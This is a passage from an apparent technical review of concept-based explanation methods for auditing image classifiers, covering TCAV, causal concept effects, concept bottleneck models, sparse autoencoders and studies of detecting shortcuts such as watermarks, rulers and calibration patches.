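| One ordinary vote | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Average of five ordinary votes | – | – | 0.22 |
| Smooth, κ = 1 | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Smooth, κ = 1/2 (matches five runs) | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.18 |

Smoothing reduces the instability but doesn't remove it. More examples make τ smaller, which makes the curve steeper on the original scale of S. The figures in the last column therefore stay the same for an exactly neutral image, however many examples the auditor collects.

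The main guarantee is that, with the second value of κ, the class score has the same expected value as the average of s runs and no larger variance. For a neutral image, the variance is about a third lower. The proof assumes that the vector's random errors are normally distributed with a known covariance. In practice an auditor has to estimate the covariance, so the guarantee may hold only approximately.

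Reading the vote as a probability when κ = 1 also requires assuming a flat prior, meaning that every possible sensitivity was equally plausible beforehand. This assumption is doubtful if an auditor tests many concepts and expects most to have almost no effect.

Schnoor and colleagues tested the method on CUB with ten attributes, ten species and up to 400 example images. They re-estimated each vector 250 times. The version that matches several runs had the lowest variance, as predicted. The ranking of the concepts hardly changed, so the main benefit is a better account of uncertainty.

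They advise auditors to put all their examples into one vector, whereas Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging several runs. The two recommendations are compatible because they apply to different kinds of vote. Averaging helps when each vote has to be 0 or 1, while a smooth vote gets the same benefit from a single, more precise vector.

Smoothing can't correct a vector that points in the wrong direction. Some CUB attributes are more common in certain species, so a vector for an attribute may partly represent the species. When the researchers built a comparison vector from differences within each species, its class scores were sometimes quite different from the ordinary vector's.

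### Sensitivity to a direction and the effect of a concept

Even a perfectly stable TCAV score describes what happens when someone changes the activations. An auditor usually wants to know what would happen if the concept in the image changed. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define that effect as

CaCE = E[f(image) | do(concept = 1)] − E[f(image) | do(concept = 0)]

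E is the average over images and f is the classifier's output. The notation "do" means that someone adds or removes the concept and leaves everything else unchanged. This differs from comparing images that have the concept with images that don't, because those images may also differ in other ways.

Their demonstration used pictures of a single bar, which a network had to classify as horizontal or vertical. In the training data, 90% of horizontal bars were red and 90% of vertical bars were green. The researchers then changed only the colour of each test bar, and the network's predictions stayed the same. The causal effect of colour was therefore zero, but its TCAV score was 1.0. Goyal and colleagues think the correlation between colour and orientation probably caused the high score, as in the example of red triangles.

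The two can also differ because the directional derivative describes a tiny step, while adding stripes to a horse changes its activations a great deal. A step along the vector may also lead to activations that no real image would produce.

Measuring the causal effect requires edited images, such as the X-rays with swapped laterality markers or the birds in SUB with one feature replaced. Where editing by hand is impractical, Goyal and colleagues train a generative model to produce pairs of images that differ in one concept. But the generator can learn the same correlations as the classifier. If cars and bicycles usually appear together in its training data, the generator may add a car whenever it adds a bicycle. Some concepts can't change alone even in principle. For example, a green bar can't become red without ceasing to be green.

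### When the audit images change the answer

In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) found that TCAV results can also depend on correlations in the images an auditor uses. They trained a skin-cancer classifier on photographs, some with an artificial microscope ring around the lesion and none with a timestamp. They then audited it with several sets of images that differed in how often timestamps and rings appeared together.

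Rane and colleagues measured how far each TCAV score was from 0.5 and expressed it as a share of the total for nine artefacts and nine diagnoses. An equal share would be 5.6%. The timestamp's share ranged from 0.5% to 11% depending on the audit set. They treat zero as the correct share because the classifier was trained without timestamps and so could not have learned to rely on them. That is slightly too strong, since an unfamiliar timestamp might still affect the output. But the classifier was the same every time, so the variation must have come from the audit. People can also manipulate such scores deliberately.

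Rane and colleagues' own method, ICON, analyzes all the concepts and the class label together, estimating how much of the variation in a layer's activations each one explains. Where two overlap, it assigns the shared variation to the stronger one. ICON attributed less than 1% of the variation to the timestamp in every audit set. It also helped distinguish the concepts a network encodes from those it uses. The microscope ring was present in the early layers even of a classifier trained without it, but had almost disappeared by the last layers. In a classifier that had learned the ring as a shortcut, it remained important through to the logits.

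ICON's rule for sharing credit can make it miss a shortcut. In DeGrave and colleagues' X-rays, the laterality marker predicted the label perfectly, so on similar audit images ICON could credit the marker's influence to the label. The auditor would need images in which the marker and the diagnosis vary separately. ICON also relies on observed correlations, and Rane and colleagues recommend checking its results with other tests.

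Unlike TCAV, ICON measures how much the listed concepts leave unexplained. For a network that estimated people's ages from brain scans, 30 concepts and the person's true age together left about 22% of the variation in the predictions unexplained. Some of this may come from concepts missing from the list, and some from relationships that a weighted sum can't capture. ICON can't separate the two or identify the missing concepts.

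## Where do concepts come from when nobody has labelled them?

With TCAV and ICON, an auditor can test only concepts they have already thought of and found pictures for. Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models need a label for every concept in every training image, and most datasets have no such labels. One alternative is to have a language model list the concepts and a vision-language model score the images against them. The other is to search a network's activations for recurring patterns, which a person or another model then names.

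### Concepts from a language model

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned existing classifiers into bottleneck models without concept labels. For each class, they asked GPT-3, a language model, for the most important features for recognising it, the things most commonly seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. They then removed concepts that were over 30 characters long, too similar to another concept, or hardly detected by CLIP in the training images. They also removed concepts too similar to a class name, because otherwise a model could explain the prediction "zebra" with the concept "zebra".

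The dot product of CLIP's vectors for image xᵢ and for the text of concept tⱼ measures how well the two match:

Pᵢⱼ = E_I(xᵢ) · E_T(tⱼ)

Here E_I and E_T are CLIP's image and text encoders. The researchers added a linear layer to the existing classifier, with one neuron per concept, and trained each neuron's output to rise and fall with the CLIP scores for its concept. They compared the outputs and scores across the training images by rescaling both to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, cubing every value and computing the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. Cubing makes the strongest matches count most, since a value of 3 becomes 27 while 1 stays at 1. They dropped any concept whose similarity was below 0.45 on held-out images.

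Finally, they trained a linear label predictor with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, leaving 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class. The model for CUB had 211 concepts and was 74.3% accurate, compared with 76.7% for the original network. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the model had 4,505 concepts and was 72.0% accurate, compared with 76.1% for the original network.

### Machine labels and human labels

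These accuracies don't show whether the concept scores are right. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2026) compares concept labels from three vision-language models with human labels. The models are CLIP; LLaVA, which answers questions about images; and Grounding DINO, which draws a box around whatever a text describes. Vision-language-guided bottleneck models use Grounding DINO's boxes to filter out doubtful detections.

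All three models used the humans' list of concepts, so any errors came from the scoring. The first number in the table is precision, which falls when a model reports concepts that aren't in the human labels. The second is recall, which falls when a model misses concepts that are.

| Labeller | Bird photographs (CUB) | Celebrity faces | Synthetic shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.53 / 0.58 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.32 / 0.30 |
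| Grounding DINO | 0.97 / 0.90 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.64 |
| LLaVA | 0.92 / 0.66 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.13 / 0.13 |

The shapes had simple labels such as "red wall", so the poor results there are probably due to how little the images resemble the photographs these models were trained on.

Class names may partly explain the good results on CUB. The prompt for LLaVA included a class name, and De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* that the original language-guided method looks for a concept only in images of classes assigned that concept. Since CUB's concept labels follow the species, a labeller given the species could match them without detecting the feature.

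Debole and colleagues then trained bottleneck models on the machine labels. On CUB, the label-free model predicted species almost as well as a model trained on human labels (0.68 against 0.69, on a scale from 0 to 1). Its concept score, however, was only 0.25 against 0.91. The paper describes this score as the area under an ROC curve, where guessing would give 0.5. A score of 0.25 would mean that the model usually rated images without a concept above images with it, which is hard to believe, so it is safer to use the scores to rank the models than to treat them as absolute values.

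On the synthetic shapes, the label-free model was nearly perfect at the task (0.96), but its concept score was 0.31. Its leakage was 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.18 for the model trained on human labels. On CUB, its measured leakage was almost zero, but the measure detects leakage only when the predicted concepts predict the class better than the true ones do, and CUB's true concepts already predict the class very well.

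The language model's list can also be wrong. In published lists for CUB that the developers had already filtered, Debole and colleagues found concepts such as "Loud, rasping voice", which no photograph can show, "A Mohs hardness of 10" and "A trackpad or mouse". De Santis and colleagues found "warm to the touch" among the concepts for skin lesions. A classifier can still give such a concept a score and a weight, and an auditor would have to work out what the score measures.

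### Random words as concepts

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2026) replaced the concepts in a label-free model with random strings of letters, and then with terms from Roman law. Accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes was still above 85% with either list.

This can happen because the concept layer and the label predictor are both linear. Suppose a network has two activations, a₁ and a₂, and the best logit for some class is 3a₁ + a₂. Two meaningless concepts happen to have the scores a₁ + a₂ and a₁ − a₂. If the label predictor gives them weights of 2 and 1, the logit is

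2(a₁ + a₂) + 1(a₁ − a₂) = 3a₁ + a₂

The model has reproduced the ordinary classifier, and the names of the concepts made no difference. This works best when there are many concepts and the label predictor can use all of them. In studies cited by De Santis and colleagues, the threshold is roughly half as many concepts as activations.

Tapli and colleagues prevent the two layers from merging by putting a nonlinear step inside the concept layer. This makes accuracy depend on the choice of concepts, but graded scores can still leak information, as they did in Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits. An auditor can also replace the concept list with random words. If the model is just as accurate with them, its accuracy is no evidence that the named concepts matter.

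### Factorising the activations

The second route starts from what the network has learned. *CRAFT*, one of the discovery methods, collects the images that a network assigns to a class, including those it gets wrong, and cuts them into crops. It runs each crop through the network and records the activations at one layer. The result is a table A with a row for each crop and a column for each activation. Non-negative matrix factorisation then looks for two smaller tables, U and W, that contain no negative numbers and minimise

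½ ‖A − UWᵀ‖²

The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared entries. Each column of W is a direction in the activations that serves as a concept, and each row of U gives the strength of every concept in one crop.

Suppose a layer has three activations and the crops come from pictures of chain saws. The method finds two concepts, with directions (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1).

| Crop | Activations | Strength of concept 1 | Strength of concept 2 |
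|---|---|---|---|
| Saw blade | (2, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Leaves | (0, 2, 2) | 0 | 2 |
| Blade among leaves | (2, 1, 2) | 1 | 1 |

The last row is the sum of the two directions. Strengths can't be negative, so concepts can only add to one another, which makes it natural to read them as parts of the image.

If the first crop were missing, the directions (2, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 1) would fit the other two crops just as well. Concept 1 would then mean "blade among leaves". When two things always appear together in the crops, the factorisation can't determine whether they are one concept or two.

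A person names each concept by looking at the crops in which it is strongest. If these crops make no sense together, *CRAFT* takes the top 10% of them and factorises their activations at an earlier layer, which can split the concept into clearer ones. To estimate how much each concept matters, it varies the concept strengths and measures how much of the variation in the output involves that concept, alone or in combination with others. Unlike TCAV, this doesn't use gradients.

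In one example, a network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The researchers named the two most influential concepts "dirt" and "ski pants". The mistake makes some sense because people often wear ski pants when they shovel snow, but few auditors would have thought to test for ski pants. The name "ski pants" is also an interpretation of a handful of crops, and the direction could instead represent bulky white fabric.

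### Sparse autoencoders

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes matrix factorisation and sparse autoencoders as two ways to rebuild activations from a set of learned directions, called a dictionary. *CRAFT* usually finds a few directions for one class, while a sparse autoencoder can learn thousands from a whole dataset, often more than the layer has neurons. One reason to learn so many is that single neurons are often polysemantic (they respond to several unrelated things), perhaps because the network has learned more features than it has neurons.

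The autoencoder's encoder turns the activations a into a list of strengths h, and its decoder turns the strengths back into approximate activations â:

h = ReLU(W_Eᵀ(a − b) + b_E)

â = W_Dᵀh + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. W_E and W_D are learned weights, b and b_E are learned offsets, and each row of W_D is one direction in the dictionary. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ hⱼ

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activations. The second penalises large total strength, and λ sets how much that matters.

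Suppose the activations are (3, 4), the offsets are zero and the dictionary holds the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Strengths of 3, 4 and 0 rebuild the activations exactly, and so do strengths of 0, 0 and 5. With λ = 0.1, the first solution has a penalty of 0.7 and the second 0.5, so training favours the single direction. Training also shrinks its strength slightly, from 5 to 4.95, where the error is 0.0025 and the penalty 0.495, for a total of 0.4975 instead of 0.5.

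This objective rewards short descriptions of the activations, regardless of whether each direction matches something a person can name. Alshami and colleagues' benchmark suggests that many directions don't.

### Naming the directions

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image vectors. They automatically named each of its directions after the word with the closest CLIP vector, chosen from the 20,000 most common English words. They then trained a sparse linear classifier on the strengths of these named directions, which made the system a bottleneck model.

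With one version of CLIP, Rao and colleagues' concept bottleneck was 72.9% accurate on ImageNet, compared with 67.5% for a label-free bottleneck and 73.3% for a linear classifier trained directly on CLIP's output. The same concept dictionary worked for four datasets, although they had trained it on a fifth.

In a user study, people found the directions more consistent than CLIP's own neurons. Consistency fell as the match between a direction and its name got weaker. Some consistent directions had the wrong name, partly because of the vocabulary. With "bridge" removed from the vocabulary, two directions for bridges were named "prague" and "lisbon". With "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" added, the directions received those more precise names. An auditor who read "prague" in an explanation might suspect that the classifier recognises cities.

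*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) names a neuron by comparing the images that activate it with similar images that don't, which should help to exclude features that merely appear alongside the right one. The paper reports that the method still made odd errors, naming a neuron for scenes with several trees "cedar_of_lebanon" and a direction for elephants "elephant_tree", which is a plant. Simpler methods named the elephant direction correctly. The contrastive method got it wrong because the comparison removed too much of what the elephant pictures had in common.

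Newer systems also show where a concept appears. According to idw's *When AI reveals what it sees* (2026), a team at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics has built a model that names concepts in each small patch of an image and shows the regions that led to a result. A person still has to check the names, but seeing the regions makes a wrong one easier to notice.

Rao and colleagues also tested whether the names were accurate enough to guide edits to the model. They trained a bottleneck on photographs in which land birds always appeared on land and water birds always on water, then deleted every concept that didn't describe a bird. Accuracy rose from 57.5% to 71.3% for water birds on land, and from 71.3% to 86.6% for land birds on water. Deleting the bird concepts instead reduced both to under 29%. The names were therefore roughly right, but the model that kept only bird concepts still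 classified water birds much more accurately on water (91.4%) than on land, so some information about the background probably remained in those concepts.

### A bottleneck from a classifier's own features

Rao and colleagues' naming method needs CLIP, but auditors usually have a different classifier. De Santis and colleagues instead fit a sparse autoencoder to the activations of any trained network. They discard directions that almost never activate, then show GPT-4.1 ten pictures that strongly activate each remaining direction and ten that don't. GPT-4.1 proposes a name for each direction but is not allowed to use a class name. They then merge directions with nearly identical names into one concept.

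The researchers treat the name as only a hypothesis about what the direction represents. They therefore have GPT-4.1 label whether each concept appears in up to 1,000 images, then train a new concept layer on those labels. Naming and labelling cost about 16 cents per concept, or around $420 for ImageNet.

To limit leakage, they restrict how many concepts contribute to a prediction. A concept's contribution is the absolute value of its score multiplied by its weight for the class. The Number of Contributing Concepts is how many of the largest contributions are needed to reach 95% of the total, averaged over images and classes. If the contributions are 6, 3, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the first three add up to 9.6 out of 10, so the number is 3. The table compares accuracy when the average is 5.

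| | CUB | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| Bottleneck from its own features | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| Label-free bottleneck | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| Discover-then-name (better of two versions) | 48.1% | 43.9% | 60.2% |
| Concepts in the bottleneck from its own features | 278 | 73 | 2,648 |

The label-free bottleneck does much better when more concepts can contribute, averaging 71.1% accuracy on CUB across limits of 5 to 30 concepts. Much of its usual performance therefore depends on many small contributions.

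The limit reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it. On CUB, De Santis and colleagues' real concepts beat random words when three to five concepts contributed, but not by much when ten or more did. Even with a strict limit, random words did far better than guessing. The original language-guided method, however, matched the unrestricted network even when it used random words and an average of only 1.5 concepts. It labels a concept only in images of particular classes, so learning the concept is almost the same as learning the class.

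This process can introduce new errors. Some concepts for moles referred to skin tone, which De Santis and colleagues attribute to GPT-4.1 over-interpreting the highlighting they had added to the pictures. No human checked the concept labels, so although the model predicted its own concepts well on CUB, this shows only that GPT-4.1's labels were consistent enough to learn.

The bottleneck shares the original network's early layers, but its concept layer and label predictor are new, so similar accuracy doesn't show that the two models make the same mistakes or rely on the same features. If the bottleneck uses a suspicious concept, the auditor still has to test whether the original classifier uses it too.

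### Different runs, different concepts

A sparse autoencoder starts training from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. Fel and colleagues trained the same autoencoder four times on the same activations, changing only the seed. To compare two of the resulting dictionaries, they paired the directions in one with those in the other so that the average cosine similarity was as high as possible. For one common type of autoencoder on DINOv2, a large vision network, the average was about 0.5. As a first approximation, they take this to mean that half of the concepts survive a rerun and half are new, but the average would also be 0.5 if the directions in every pair were 60 degrees apart.

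The second most important concept for "rabbit" in one run had no close match in the other, where the nearest direction had a similarity of 0.58. Two auditors following the same procedure could therefore give different accounts of the same classifier.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) also reports that the random seed can substantially affect how well a single autoencoder neuron matches a known concept, although the overall trends were stable across ten seeds.

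Dictionary size also matters. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from a known dictionary so they could check which directions an autoencoder recovered. One common type of autoencoder matched the true directions with an average similarity of 0.98 when there were 3,072, but only 0.18 when there were 12,288. In a real network the true directions are unknown, so an auditor can't look up the right size.

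Two methods partly remedy this instability. Fel and colleagues require every direction to be a weighted average of real activations, which made dictionaries about as stable as those from older methods such as matrix factorisation. Choi and colleagues replace the encoder, which estimates all the strengths in one step, with a calculation that optimises them separately for each input. This recovered the artificial dictionaries almost perfectly. On real vision and language networks, it improved agreement between dictionaries from different seeds by 17.6% over the average of six autoencoders.

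It is worth checking whether concepts reappear across training runs, because sensible names can appear even when the model has learned nothing. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) describes autoencoders trained on a language model with random weights. Automatic tests could still give high scores to explanations of their features, but few of the features reappeared with a different seed. In trained models, a large share did. An auditor can therefore train several autoencoders and give more weight to concepts that recur, though a recurring concept can still have the wrong name.

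### Lists too long to read

Nobody is likely to check 4,505 concepts for ImageNet, or even 2,648. Dictionaries also contain near-duplicates, and *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence that they often contain pairs of almost exactly opposite directions. Limiting the number of concepts per prediction shortens each explanation but doesn't shorten the full list.

*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) shortens the list itself. It starts with an empty bottleneck and a black-box classifier that acts as a teacher. In each round, it finds the images on which the bottleneck's output differs most from the teacher's, looks for regions that affect the teacher's output but not the bottleneck's, and adds the concept from those regions that best explains the difference. On a set of ten easily distinguished classes, one round added the concept of a toothed chain, which helped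 the bottleneck recognise chain saws, and another added small spheres, which helped it recognise golf balls.

On five of six image datasets, the resulting bottlenecks needed 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a linear classifier that used the whole dictionary. Accuracy was usually close to the teacher's. On the sixth dataset, which covered skin lesions, the bottleneck still needed about half of the active dictionary.

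With only a few dozen concepts, a person can check every name, as Stammer and colleagues recommend. It is also practical to name concepts by experiment, for example by editing an image to see whether a direction follows colour or shape. Stammer and colleagues warn that the bottleneck will copy any shortcut the teacher relies on. That would be a defect in a finished product, but seeing the shortcut among the concepts would help an auditor learn what the teacher relies on.

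### What discovery adds to an audit

A language model asked how to recognise COVID-19 on an X-ray would probably list lung findings. Asking it what is commonly seen around a class might catch a familiar shortcut such as snow, but its answer would draw on general knowledge about the class, not on the particular network or dataset. A dictionary learned from the activations of DeGrave and colleagues' network could include a direction for the laterality markers even if nobody had suspected them.

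Discovery can also miss a shortcut. Stammer and colleagues point out that their method can't select a concept missing from the dictionary, even if the teacher depends on it. A direction that mixes the marker with part of the shoulder might be named "shoulder", and a reader would overlook it.

The main drawback of discovered concepts is that their meaning isn't fixed. An auditor who tests "striped" with a chosen set of pictures can reuse those pictures on a later version of the classifier. But a discovered direction belongs to one dictionary for one network, and its name may change with the seed, the vocabulary or the model that proposes names. An auditor who finds a suspicious direction can collect or edit images that show the suspected feature and test the classifier on those, so that the result no longer depends on the dictionary.

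## Which faults have concept audits found in image classifiers, and which do they miss?

Concept audits have found that some image classifiers rely on palm trees, sticking plasters and coloured stickers. Such a finding is much more convincing when someone confirms it without using the explanation, for example by adding stickers to new images and counting how many predictions change. Nobody ran this kind of check on the eye-disease classifier that seemed to give too much weight to one kind of aneurysm, so that fault remains a plausible guess.

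### Searching neurons by text

One way to audit an existing network is to give each neuron a position in the space that CLIP uses for images and text. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) collected the images that activated each neuron most strongly and cropped them to the part responsible. They passed the crops through CLIP's image encoder and averaged the results to get the neuron's position. About 30 crops per neuron were enough. They then used concept relevance propagation, which works backwards from a prediction, to estimate how much each neuron contributed to it.

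The auditor writes two lists in plain text, one of valid features for a class and one of spurious features. Each neuron gets a score for each list:

score = highest value, over the concepts on the list, of [s(concept, neuron) − s(empty text, neuron)]

Here s is cosine similarity, and the second term subtracts the neuron's similarity to a description with no content. Suppose a neuron's similarity is 0.30 to "palm tree", 0.18 to "curved horns" and 0.21 to the empty description. If "palm tree" is the only concept on the spurious list and "curved horns" is the only one on the valid list, the neuron scores 0.09 for spurious features and −0.03 for valid ones, so the auditor would treat it as spurious. A neuron that scores below zero on both lists matches none of the listed concepts, and someone has to look at its crops.

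### Oxen and palm trees

Dreyer and colleagues applied SemanticLens to ResNet50v2, a standard network trained on ImageNet. For the class "ox", the valid features included curved horns, a wide muzzle and a large muscular body. A text search found several neurons that contributed to "ox" predictions but matched none of the concepts the researchers had listed. They then looked at the crops for these neurons and identified the shortcuts as Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, all of which often appear in ImageNet's pictures of oxen.

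To check the finding, the researchers generated pictures containing the spurious features with Stable Diffusion. They measured the AUC, which here is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen photograph of an ox a higher "ox" logit than a randomly chosen generated picture. The AUC was above 0.98 for pictures that showed only a palm tree, only a cart or only an Indian person. It fell to 0.91 for pictures that combined all three, and the network ranked "ox" among its top five predictions for more than half of those pictures.

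This confirms that the background raises the "ox" logit. The network has also learned a good deal about oxen, since a real ox still got the higher logit in 91% of pairs. The comparison is between real and generated images, so style differences may have affected the exact figure.

Dreyer and colleagues then checked 26 more ImageNet classes and found that the network used spurious or background features in every one. It used snow for "shovel", children for "screwdriver" and Black people for "steel drum". The "steel drum" association could make the classifier unfair as well as inaccurate. However, the standard was strict, because a class passed only if all of its relevant neurons matched valid concepts. A neuron can contribute to a prediction without often changing it, so a test like the one for "ox" is needed to measure how often it changes the prediction.

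The method works best when each neuron responds to one thing. In VGG-16, an older network, many neurons matched neither list, partly because they were polysemantic. If half of a neuron's crops show wheels and half show fur, their average may not resemble either.

### A melanoma classifier and the ABCDE rule

Dermatologists look for melanoma using the ABCDE rule (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolving). Dreyer and colleagues turned each letter into a concept, such as "ragged border" for B and "blue-white veil" for C. A single photograph can't show a lesion changing over time, so they used "crusty surface" for E. They then audited a VGG-16 network they had trained to separate melanoma from other lesions in ISIC 2019, a public collection of skin photographs. They used a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions instead of the general one.

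The network had neurons for some of the right signs, including blue-white veils and irregular streaks. It also had neurons for red skin, blue plasters and rulers. Red skin and plasters contributed strongly to the "other" class, while rulers contributed slightly more to "melanoma".

The researchers confirmed that the network was sensitive to these artefacts by pasting rulers and plasters from real photographs onto clean ones, and giving clean photographs a red tint. Even after a first attempt at repair, the tint lowered accuracy on lesions other than melanoma by more than 20%. If red skin is evidence for "other", the tint should have made those images easier to classify. The difference may arise because a tint colours both the lesion and the surrounding skin. An explanation can therefore identify a feature that matters and still mislead an auditor about its effect.

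### Stickers beside benign lesions

Another collection of ISIC photographs contains a well-known shortcut. Many of its photographs of benign lesions, but none of malignant ones, come from a source that placed coloured calibration patches next to the skin. A classifier can therefore learn that a patch means "benign", which could lead it to miss a cancer.

*S²COPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) tested whether a concept generator would identify the patches without being given any information about them. A vision-language model wrote several descriptions of each image. CLIP scored each description by how well it matched that image compared with the others in the batch, and training made the model more likely to write high-scoring descriptions. A description such as "natural lighting" scores poorly because it fits many images. After training on unlabelled wildlife photographs, the model was applied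 unchanged to 29,967 skin images, where it produced concepts such as "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch".

The researchers used a linear classifier whose inputs were CLIP's scores for the discovered concepts. To measure how much it relied on the patches, they inserted a patch into photographs of malignant lesions that it had classified correctly. It then misclassified 74.9% of them.

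They used the patch concepts to flag 6,463 training images, removed those images and retrained the classifier. Of the flagged images, 95.5% came from the source with patches (precision), and the flags caught 83.4% of the images from that source (recall). The error rate after inserting a patch fell to 59.9%, which is still very high. One possible reason is that the flags missed about 1,200 images from that source (calculated from the precision and recall), which stayed in the training data.

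A larger limitation is that choosing which concepts to filter on required labels that an auditor facing an unknown shortcut wouldn't have. According to the appendix, Xiang and colleagues ranked groups of similar concepts by how well they predicted whether an image came from the source with patches, and kept the top ten. The model had proposed the patch concepts without help, and someone reading the full list might well have noticed "orange circular marker", but the study didn't test whether people would.

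### From a few examples to a labelled dataset

An auditor who has found a handful of suspicious images usually wants to find the rest. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, describe a way to do this with a concept activation vector, h, which the auditor trains on the known examples. Each remaining image then gets a bias score, calculated from its activations a:

bias score = h · a

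An image's bias score is the dot product of its activations and the vector h. If h is (0.6, 0.8), an image with activations (3, 4) scores 5.0 and one with activations (4, 1) scores 3.2. The auditor checks the highest-scoring images first, corrects their labels and retrains h, repeating this until the labels are good enough. A heatmap of the bias score then shows where the artefact is in each image, and the auditor can turn the heatmap into a mask.

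These steps are part of a procedure called Reveal2Revise, which finds a bias, models it, retrains the network to ignore it and tests the network again. Pahde and colleagues applied it to networks that detect melanoma, abnormalities of the digestive tract, enlarged hearts in chest X-rays and heart disease in electrocardiograms. Some artefacts, such as plasters and pacemakers, were already in the data, and the researchers added others. They report that the procedure found the artefacts and made the networks less dependent on them.

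The procedure has two weak points. First, a vector for an artefact can also pick up valid features, and Pahde and colleagues warn that the colours of a lesion may be mixed up with natural skin tone. Second, the procedure needs a few examples of the artefact to start from. The usual methods for finding them look for images or internal concepts that the network treats unusually, and an expert then judges whether they are suspicious. A shortcut that appears in nearly every image of a class may not look unusual, so these methods can miss it.

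### Ranking concepts by the network's mistakes

In each of these audits, a person still had to recognise the suspicious concept. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, rank concepts automatically, using images that the network has misclassified. Their method requires the correct class of each image, but not labels for which images contain a shortcut.

The main test uses Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting birds from CUB onto photographs of land or water. In 95% of the training images, the background matches the type of bird. A network trained on these images often calls a waterbird on land a landbird, which is a false negative for "waterbird". It also calls a landbird on water a waterbird, which is a false positive.

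The method assumes that in a false negative, where the classifier misses a waterbird, the bird's beak and feet are probably visible, so the missing evidence is more likely to be the water. In a false positive, the bird lacks a waterbird's features, so the water probably caused the mistake. Correcting false negatives should therefore add the shortcut from water to waterbird, and correcting false positives should remove it.

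To test each concept, Vitry and colleagues first use matrix factorisation to split the activations for a class into about ten concepts. For each misclassified image, they then change the activations in the direction that makes the correct class more likely:

new activations = a − d × ∇L(a)

L is the network's error on that image, ∇L(a) is its gradient with respect to the activations, and d is the size of the step. They recalculate the concept strengths and record which concepts have switched on or off. The score for a concept is the average of two differences:

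- the share of false negatives in which the concept is active after the step, minus the share before
- the share of false positives in which it is active before the step, minus the share after

Suppose "sea" is active in 20% of false negatives before the step and 90% after it, and in 80% of false positives before the step and 20% after it. The differences are 0.7 and 0.6, so the score is 0.65. A concept for webbed feet might already be active in most false negatives before the step, so its score would be much lower.

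On Waterbirds, concepts that scored above 0.55 were reliably about the background, which filled more than 80% of their most typical crops on average. The method did less well on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which gender predicts whether a person is blond. The concepts it flagged correlated only weakly with gender, and their crops mostly showed hair length and shape. Vitry and colleagues suggest that no concept built from small crops can capture gender, because it is visible across the whole face, although hair length can partly stand in for it.

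The argument about mistakes can also fail. If a waterbird's feet are hidden in long grass, correcting the prediction may add "webbed feet" and make this valid concept look suspicious. More seriously for an auditor, the method can miss a real shortcut. A network that relied on the laterality markers in DeGrave and colleagues' X-rays would make few mistakes on test images from the same sources, leaving the method almost none to analyze. Vitry and colleagues recommend stress tests or images from elsewhere in such cases, but these may contain the same shortcut.

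### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

The best-known study of whether concept methods can reveal a shortcut the auditor hasn't thought of had discouraging results. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted three shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a slight blur in the background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared only on images of children who had not reached puberty.

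The researchers tested directly whether each network had learned a shortcut. They added the shortcut to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the linked class. They classified a network as relying on the shortcut if more than 85% of predictions switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every class and every shortcut.

TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them by name, but it had trouble detecting the blur even then. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, the scores for a network that relied on a shortcut did not differ significantly from those for a normal one. An auditor would have had no reason to suspect a problem, although the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the scores were the same. TCAV did avoid false alarms, whereas heatmaps often highlighted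 the tag even in networks that didn't rely on it.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. When the classifier used a shortcut, only the group given both TCAV results and a warning about possible shortcuts rejected it, with a median rating of 2. Without the warning, the median was 3 among people given TCAV results and 4 among people given no explanation.

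These results are unsurprising for a method that tests only the concepts an auditor supplies. The trouble with the blur also suggests that even an auditor who suspects the right shortcut may not be able to represent it well as a concept.

### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations may contain evidence of a shortcut even when people can't see it. For each planted shortcut, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't, using simple images of shapes. They then trained another classifier to predict, from a single explanation, which kind of network had produced it, and tested it on explanations from networks not used in its training. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

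| Type of explanation | Accuracy on dSprites | Accuracy on 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|
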